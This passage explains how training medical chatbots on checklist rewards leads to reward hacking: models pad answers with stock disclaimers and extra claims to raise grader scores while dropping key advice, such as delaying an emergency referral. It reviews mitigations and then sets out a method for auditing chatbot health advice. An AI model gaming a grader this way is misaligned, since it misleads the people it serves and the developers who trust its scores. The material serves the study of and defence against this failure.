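Training improved completeness and made everything else worse. Mahmoud and colleagues think the checklists caused this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain but hard to list all the ways it could mislead.

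The model made its largest gains on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. It satisfied 25.6% of those criteria before training and 60.4% afterward. On criteria that required a specific medical fact, the share rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The longer answers also contained more false claims. Higher scores on the "include this" criteria were associated with more false claims, but not with a higher share of false claims. The model may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, though that doesn't help a reader who acts on a false one.

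The 78.4% figure partly reflects the judges' instructions. They were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Judges with different instructions might have rated the trained model higher. On HealthBench questions, the same judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, instead of 1.02.

### When easy points make up for a missed decision

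*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the same pattern mainly to adding up scores on the criteria, because an answer can then make up for missing the most important point by satisfying several easy criteria.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists and scored it from 0 to 100 on two measures. *Coverage* was its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, the kind that training rewarded. *Appropriateness* was its score on HealthBench's physician-written consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training. These consensus criteria cover, for example, whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear.

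Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement. The researchers retrained the model, saving copies along the way, and found that most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

One test question was just "My baby has a fever". The trained model's answer was 10,890 characters long, or several pages, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first was that excess text should not distract a parent from an emergency referral. The second was that the answer should either ask for the missing details that decide whether the baby needs emergency care or give advice for the likely possibilities. In another case, the trained model didn't advise calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer.

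The researchers also looked for the problem before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

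The paraphrase shows how much the reward can change when the meaning stays the same. Compared with that change, deleting the main advice and recommending a needless test made almost no difference, but naming one more item raised the reward. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main advice and gaining a medical term.

Length alone didn't explain the fall in appropriateness. When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting didn't help either, and appropriateness was 25.3.

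Checklist training can make answers more or less appropriate, depending on the type of task. In a separate comparison that used four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

The proposed solution in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to put related criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names a fault that loses all of the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The reward becomes:

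reward = total weight of the groups passed ÷ total weight of all groups

One of the training questions came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The researchers grouped the 32 criteria in its original checklist under recognizing an emergency, explaining the possible causes, describing the likely tests and communicating clearly. An answer that treated the situation as non-urgent would fail the emergency group, even if it met that group's other requirements.

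When criteria are grouped, a stock sentence that meets one of them adds almost nothing, on average, to the score of an otherwise bad answer. Suppose a group has three criteria, each with a weight of 1, and the model meets each one independently of the others. In an ordinary checklist, meeting one more criterion always adds 1 to the total before division. In the grouped version, it adds 3 if the answer also meets the other two, and otherwise adds nothing. If the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 2.43 on average (3 × 0.9 × 0.9). If it meets each of them only 10% of the time, meeting the third adds 0.03.

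The researchers tested several versions, with three training runs of each.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary checklist | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with no rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
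| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary checklist plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses, plus that criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Ordinary checklist training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of those points, about a third. The full method recovered 10.8 points (38%) and also improved coverage. Failure clauses accounted for 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

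Strict all-or-nothing groups may not be necessary. Allowing partial credit for a group worked about as well, and so did having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score. In all these versions, no criterion earns points on its own.

The results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that checklists leave out important things. Adding one criterion to the ordinary checklist, on whether the answer stayed on topic and suited the user, recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did. This test was easier to pass because the new criterion was close to what the physicians' criteria measured, but combining the two changes worked best. Missing criteria and simply adding up the criteria probably both contribute to the problem.

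None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. Points from different groups still add up, and the full method's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. However, the model trained with the full method answered the question about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. The original model isn't clearly better overall, since it met far fewer of the specific requirements. Two AI judges compared medical answers without a checklist. One usually preferred the original model, and the other usually preferred the model trained with grouped criteria.

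### What might happen with the ten news criteria?

Neither experiment used the news criteria, so what follows is an inference from how the scoring works. Suppose that a user with a 1% ten-year risk of a heart attack, who recently had a bleeding ulcer, asks about taking the invented heart drug. Here are two possible answers:

> *Stock answer:* This drug may help protect your heart. Like most medicines, it has side effects, including bleeding. Other ways to lower your risk include statins, exercise and not smoking. The drug is available on prescription, and the price depends on your insurance.

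> *Direct answer:* This drug would probably do you more harm than good. Among 1,000 people with your heart risk, it prevents two or three heart attacks over ten years and causes about five serious bleeds. Your recent ulcer makes a bleed more likely. Not smoking and controlling your blood pressure would protect your heart without that risk.

The direct answer gets the decision right, while the stock answer doesn't account for the ulcer. The table scores both under Media Doctor's milder wording, which requires only a mention of harms, costs and alternatives. The table omits the criteria on novelty and news releases as not applicable and weights the other eight equally.

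| Group | Criterion | Stock answer | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Benefits | Not met | Met |
| Decision | Harms | Met | Met |
| Decision | Alternatives | Met | Met |
| Decision | Disease-mongering | Met | Met |
| Practical details | Costs | Met | Not met |
| Practical details | Availability | Met | Not met |
| Reliability | Evidence | Not met | Not met |
| Reliability | Sources and conflicts of interest | Not met | Not met |
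| | **Score, separate criteria** | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **4 of 8 (50%)** |
| | **Score, grouped criteria** | **2 of 8 (25%)** | **4 of 8 (50%)** |

Training would favor the stock answer if the criteria were scored separately. If they are grouped, the stock answer fails the decision group because it gives no number for the benefit, and it keeps only the two points for practical details.

The scores depend on how the criteria are grouped. If alternatives belonged with costs and availability, each answer would pass one group worth three points, and they would tie at 38%. Deciding which criteria a patient needs together is a medical judgment.

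Grouping alone is also easy to get around. If the stock answer added that 3 in 100 people had a heart attack with the drug and 4 in 100 without it, it would pass the decision group and score 75%, while still omitting the ulcer. A failure clause could prevent this by failing the decision group whenever an answer omits something the user mentioned that could make the drug dangerous. The stock answer would then go back to 25%.

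Training a model on separate criteria wouldn't necessarily remove the right decision from its answers. The direct answer could keep its decision and add the stock sentences about price and prescriptions, which would raise its score to 75%. Those sentences are the same for almost every drug, but weighing the ulcer against the heart risk takes medical reasoning. A model that often gets the reasoning wrong can raise its score more reliably by adding the sentences. A model that can do both may still bury the advice, as happened for the parent of the baby with a fever.

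The "not applicable" verdict would create another loophole, because a model could learn to avoid failing a criterion by leaving out the information the grader needs to judge it. To prevent this, developers would have to make the training reward count missing information as a failure, or use the question to choose which criteria apply before the model answers.

### Would larger models do the same?

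The models in the two main experiments had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were much less capable than the leading chatbots of late 2026. A more capable model might reach the right decision more easily and gain less from stock sentences, but it might also be better at finding a grader's weaknesses. The increase in wrong credits was similar at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, though a far larger model might behave differently. Companies may also combine checklists with other rewards that limit the damage.

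No clinicians judged the trained models' answers in either experiment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. On other HealthBench answers, this model agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 compared with 0.65). It did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 compared with 0.57).

The size of the effect also depended on the judge. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers, from 33.7 to 14.4 when GPT-5.6-luna did, and from only 78.0 to 69.8 when the judge came from the same family as the training grader. The judges agreed on the direction, so a single odd judge is unlikely to explain the result, but the true loss could be much smaller than 28 points. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much their results would vary between runs.

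### Other ways to limit reward hacking

The simplest precaution is to keep some criteria out of training and use them only for testing. The physicians' criteria revealed the fall in appropriateness because they hadn't been part of the reward. Keeping criteria separate detects the problem but doesn't prevent it, and it stops working if anyone adds those criteria to the reward.

A developer can also stop training before the damage grows. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel of expensive judges. They had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how likely it was to produce the same text without the checklist. With a weak grader, this likelihood rose at first and then leveled off or fell. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's scores were no use as a warning because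 they rose almost to the end.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took another approach, leaving a random part of each checklist out of the reward at every training step. Within a step, all answers to the same question were scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. A stock sentence earned points only on steps that included the criterion it satisfied.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with the full checklist. Its score on difficult HealthBench questions, as graded by a stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training grader's score on the same questions kept rising, to 72%. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average over those later steps to 30.1%. Across all model sizes, the largest gains were 3 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science.

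The method mostly slowed the decline instead of producing a better model. Peak scores were about the same with and without it, so stopping near step 240 would have worked at least as well if the developer knew when to stop. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones was also slightly worse, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the points the model was learning to exploit.

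Yang and colleagues also point out that a shortcut spreads faster if the same criterion is used to grade many questions. This would be a particular risk with the news criteria, which are the same for every question.

The criteria can also change during training. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier or original version, then write new criteria for differences that the checklist missed. Their method improved results by up to 8% over a fixed checklist, but on science and general tasks rather than medical advice. *MetaRubric* (2026) also uses the model's own answers to adapt the checklist.

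*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a model fewer ways to fool the grader. It uses ordinary programs to check criteria where possible and shows the grading model only what it needs for each remaining criterion. For the news criteria, a program could check whether an answer contains a price, but not whether the price is useful to the person asking.

Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one language model writes a deliberately bad answer that satisfies every criterion, and another confirms that the fault is serious. A third then revises the checklist to catch it, and the cycle repeats. For a question about the capital of France, an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia earned full marks on one simple checklist. This process might find loopholes in the grouped news criteria,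 such as the one exploited by the stock answer about the heart drug with a number added for the benefit.

Grading with the repaired checklists identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for checklists that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the repaired checklists had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. The training questions were not specifically medical. The process also relies on a language model to identify bad answers. If that model fails to identify the heart drug as dangerous after a bleeding ulcer, the repaired checklist may still reward an answer that recommends it.

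A developer can also use a checklist to choose good examples instead of as a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model to imitate answers that had each scored best out of six on a checklist. Its appropriateness rose from the original model's 54.1 to 66.3, and its overall HealthBench score was about the same as with grouped criteria. However, its score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points.

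## How should an audit with these criteria be run?

An outside auditor wants to measure how often a chatbot's answers meet each criterion, and to let others check the result. Published studies of chatbots' health answers have often made checking impossible. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 of these studies in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. Only 54 gave the date the researchers questioned the chatbot, and all but one left out the details needed to identify the model's version.

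That review led to CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems that such studies should report. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) describes how 531 people voted on draft items before a panel of 48 agreed on the final list.

CHART is a good guide to what an auditor should write down, but a bad study can comply with it. A companion article in The BMJ, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), illustrates the checklist with an invented study whose authors knew which chatbot they were rating and didn't test whether its answers were reproducible. The study satisfied the checklist because they disclosed both limitations. An auditor therefore also needs a procedure, and the one below combines CHART's items with lessons from the earlier sections.

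### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from the public, in their own words. Chatbots' answers depend on how a question is phrased, and according to the companion article, clinicians and patients phrase things differently. Possible sources are search logs, patient forums and messages to helplines, with identifying details removed.

The auditor should then draw questions at random from a large pool. Luo and colleagues chose 15 search terms from Google Trends and acknowledged that their statistical results apply only to those terms. A random draw lets the auditor generalize to the whole pool, though not to people whose questions aren't in it.

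Next, two people should independently remove questions that aren't about an intervention. For example, they would keep "Does creatine help memory?" but move "Why am I always tired?" to a separate set for symptoms and emergencies. That set needs its own criteria, such as whether the answer directs people to care quickly enough. The two sets should be scored separately because a combined average wouldn't accurately describe either one.

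The auditor should keep the questions private until all the answers are collected, because a company could otherwise tune its chatbot to those questions. CHART calls for publishing the prompts, so the auditor can release them with the results and draw new ones for the next audit.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose that the true pass rate on a criterion is about 30%, and the auditor wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula is:

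n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected pass rate and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.30 and d = 0.05, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or 323 independent answers. An auditor who can't estimate the pass rate should use p = 0.50, which gives the largest sample, 385.

| Independent answers | Margin of error for a 30% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13 percentage points |
| 81 | 10 percentage points |
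| 323 | 5 percentage points |
| 897 | 3 percentage points |

Most published studies are near the top of this table. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies. The median number of answers that people rated was 48 in studies of patient education and 50 in studies of answers to patients' questions.

"Not applicable" verdicts raise the number of questions needed. The costs criterion applied to 84% of American news stories. If it applied to the same share of the auditor's questions, the auditor would need about 385 questions to get 323 usable verdicts on costs.

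Repeated answers to one question don't count as independent. An auditor who asked about the same drug 323 times would learn a great deal about that question and almost nothing about the rest. The effective sample size is roughly:

effective answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between verdicts on answers to the same question. Suppose an auditor asks 65 questions five times each and r is 0.6. The 325 answers are equivalent to only about 96 independent ones (325 ÷ 3.4), and the margin of error is 9 points instead of 5. Verdicts on different questions about the same popular drug are also correlated, though less strongly, so the auditor should either limit the number of such questions or allow for the correlation when calculating the margin.

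Comparing chatbots takes large samples too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 30% and 40%, an auditor would need about 355 independent answers from each chatbot. Giving both the same questions usually lowers that number, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* (2026) tested five chatbots on the same 61 questions, which were too few to detect an overall difference in safety. All five gave some unsafe or potentially misleading content.

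### Collecting the answers

The auditor should test the product through the app or website that people use, because a developer's direct connection to the same model may lack the search tool or the ads. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026), a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, took this approach and treated each product, with its recorded settings, as what was being tested.

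For every answer, the auditor should record:

- the product, the plan (free or paid) and the model version, if the company discloses it
- the date, city, country and language
- whether web search and memory of past chats were on
- the exact question, the full answer and its links
- a screenshot that includes any ads

The date matters even when the version seems clear, because a company can update a model without announcing it. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026) notes that one chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. Location can change both the medical advice and the correct price. CHART covers most of this list, but its checklist has no item for ads or for memory of past chats.

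The auditor should start a new chat for each question, because earlier messages can influence later answers. They should ask every question at least three times, since a single answer can't show whether the chatbot would include the same warning again. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI health answers, and only eight assessed whether repeated answers were consistent. The review covers work published up to July 2025, just before the CHART guideline appeared, so it can't show whether CHART has helped.

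All the chatbots should get a given question on the same day, in random order. Otherwise, an update halfway through the week could affect one chatbot's answers about cancer and another's answers about vitamins.

Some chatbots will reply with a question. The auditor should write a standard response in advance, such as "I'm 55, I live in Ohio and I take no other medicines," and use it with every chatbot. The auditor also has to decide beforehand whether raters will judge the first reply or the whole exchange.

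### Writing the scoring guide

New raters will need detailed explanations of the criteria as well as the one-line versions, because even working health reporters needed them. In AHCJ's *New tip sheet expands on HealthNewsReview.org criteria*, the health journalist Tara Haelle recalls that she and her colleagues struggled with some of the criteria, so she asked Schwitzer to explain them in detail in his AHCJ interview.

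A useful guide gives a passing example, a failing example and a ruling on at least one borderline case. These use the invented heart drug and the stricter wording suggested earlier for AI answers:

| Criterion | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | "10 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people over ten years" | "Cuts heart attacks by 25%" | "Prevents one heart attack for every 100 people treated", with no time period | Unsatisfactory |
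| Harms | "5 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 people over ten years" | "Bleeding is rare" | Gives the frequency of bruising but not of serious bleeding | Unsatisfactory |
| Costs | "About $40 a month in the US without insurance, as of November 2026" | "The price depends on your insurance" | Gives no price but asks about the user's country and insurance | Satisfactory |
| Alternatives | "A statin prevents about as many heart attacks and causes fewer bleeds" | "Other options include statins and exercise" | Compares the drug with exercise but omits the treatment that guidelines recommend first | Unsatisfactory |

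Other auditors might rule differently on the borderline cases. It matters most that all raters follow the same ruling and that readers can see it.

Raters should try the guide on 20 or 30 practice answers, discuss their disagreements and revise the wording. The auditor then finalizes the guide and leaves the practice answers out of the results. Yang, Ko and Woo also recommend practice rounds, along with definitions and sample answers for each score. Five of the 71 studies they reviewed did not define what they were rating, and "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others.

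Two people should also decide which criteria are "not applicable" to each question before anyone sees an answer. Missing information then counts as unsatisfactory rather than "not applicable", so a chatbot can't improve its pass rate by leaving things out. The novelty criterion needs an exception because it may become relevant only when an answer calls a treatment new.

### Rating the answers

Someone who isn't a rater should remove the product names and put all the answers in the same plain format. Raters may still recognize a chatbot's style, so the auditor can ask them to guess the product and can publish how often they were right. With five products, they would be right about 20% of the time by chance. Ads need a separate reviewer, because a screenshot reveals the product.

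Tam and colleagues found that 41 of their 142 studies reported blinded ratings, in which raters didn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model. Another 20 used unblinded ratings, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

At least two people should rate each answer independently. One or two raters did all the rating in 22 of the studies that Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed. Most panels consisted only of clinicians, who sometimes judged whether patients would understand an answer. Clinicians are the right people to judge harms and evidence, but patients can better judge whether an explanation of risk makes sense to them.

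If two raters can't grade every answer, an auditor can assign a second rater to a random share of the answers and report the size of that share. A 20% share of 323 answers is 65. If only one answer in ten fails a criterion, those 65 will include six or seven failures, which is too few to show whether the raters agree about failures. For criteria that answers rarely fail, the second rater should grade every answer.

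The auditor also needs a rule for disagreements between raters. Science Feedback, which asks scientists to review media articles, averages their ratings but issues no rating when they largely disagree, according to its *Process*. That is reasonable for a single article, but dropping disputed answers would distort a pass rate. If two raters both pass 50 of 100 answers, both fail 20 and split on 30, dropping the splits gives a pass rate of 71% (50 out of 70). If a third rater settled the splits, the rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. A third rater should therefore decide the split answers, and the auditor should keep the original verdicts to measure agreement.

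A language model could do some of the rating once the auditor has tested it on these criteria and kinds of answers. People should still check a random sample of the answers it passes and of those it fails.

### Checking the facts

An answer can satisfy the benefits criterion with a wrong number, so the auditor should check accuracy and report it separately. Before collecting answers, the auditor should prepare a short reference sheet for each question with the absolute effect, the serious harms, the main alternatives and a current price. According to the companion article, the most important sources are clinical guidelines based on a systematic review of the evidence, but experts may judge an answer by their own practice instead of the guideline. Huo and colleagues found that 65% of studies had defined a successful answer subjectively.

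Suppose 120 of 323 answers give an absolute effect, but 24 of those figures are wrong. The pass rate on benefits is 37%, but 30% of answers give the correct figure. Publishing both numbers shows how much of the chatbot's score comes from wrong figures.

Writing reference sheets for more than 300 questions would take experts a lot of time. Checking a random sample of 81 answers to different questions would take less time and would estimate the share of answers containing a serious error to within about 11 percentage points at worst.

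The fact-checker should also record how much harm each error could do. A price that is $5 out of date and a missing warning about stomach bleeding shouldn't count equally. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026) made safety its main outcome and scored accuracy and DISCERN separately. Assessing harm is still unusual, and only 12 of the 71 studies in the review by Yang, Ko and Woo assessed whether answers could cause it.

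### Publishing the results

For each criterion, the report should give the number of satisfactory, unsatisfactory and "not applicable" verdicts, with a margin of error. It should also give the number of answers that both raters passed, that both failed and that they split on, so readers can judge the agreement without relying on kappa alone. A total score adds little and can rank a worse answer above a better one.

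Auditors should let companies correct factual mistakes in the audit before publication, but not block it. One of Maggie Fox's complaints about HealthNewsReview.org was that it didn't ask journalists for comment before criticizing them. A fixed two-week comment period would meet that objection without much delay.

Results go out of date quickly, so an audit is most useful if repeated. The auditor can mix some of last year's answers, unlabeled, into the new batch. If raters pass more of the old answers than they did before, their standards have loosened, and part of any apparent improvement in the chatbots is due to easier grading.

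### Who should run it, and who should pay?

The rating takes a lot of work. With two raters per answer, grading three answers to each of 323 questions takes 1,938 readings per chatbot, or 9,690 for five chatbots. That is about as many as HealthNewsReview.org would have needed for all 3,222 reviews it published in its history if three people had read every story and release (9,666).

Collecting answers takes far less work than rating them, so the auditor can save all three answers to each question but, for most questions, have people rate only one, chosen at random. Rating all three for 60 of the questions would still show how much the verdicts vary. That comes to 443 answers and 886 readings per chatbot, or about 150 hours at ten minutes per reading, not counting fact-checking.

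HealthNewsReview.org shows how hard it can be to find steady funding. Nieman Lab reports that the site's first main funder, a foundation that promoted informed medical decisions, merged with Healthwise, a nonprofit publisher of patient information, which withdrew the money in 2013. A private foundation gave $1.3 million in 2014, but that grant also ran out. Poynter (2016) mentions a hiatus before new funding restarted the site. Such a gap harms an audit of chatbots more than an audit of news, because auditors can't later question a model that its company has withdrawn.

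Schwitzer found that his project fit neither the foundations that supported health care nor those that supported journalism, and he doubted that crowdfunding could replace the grants. He told Nieman Lab that he "probably did sign our death sentence" by refusing to use fewer than three reviewers per story. A future auditor could avoid that choice by planning from the start to use two raters and a sample of answers.

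AI companies could easily afford an audit, and they have the best records of what people ask and which model answered. But a company that audits its own chatbot can choose questions the chatbot answers well or withhold a bad result. Paying an outside auditor directly is only somewhat better, since the auditor will want to be hired again. Schwitzer refused industry money altogether, saying "I would rather shut it down", and his site eventually closed.

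A university or consumer organization with public or foundation funding would be the most credible auditor. If that money isn't available, several companies could pay into a common fund for a fixed number of years, with no say over the questions, the raters or the publication date. Readers might still distrust the results, so the auditor should follow CHART and, as the sixth criterion requires of news stories, disclose the funders, their role and every rater's financial interests.
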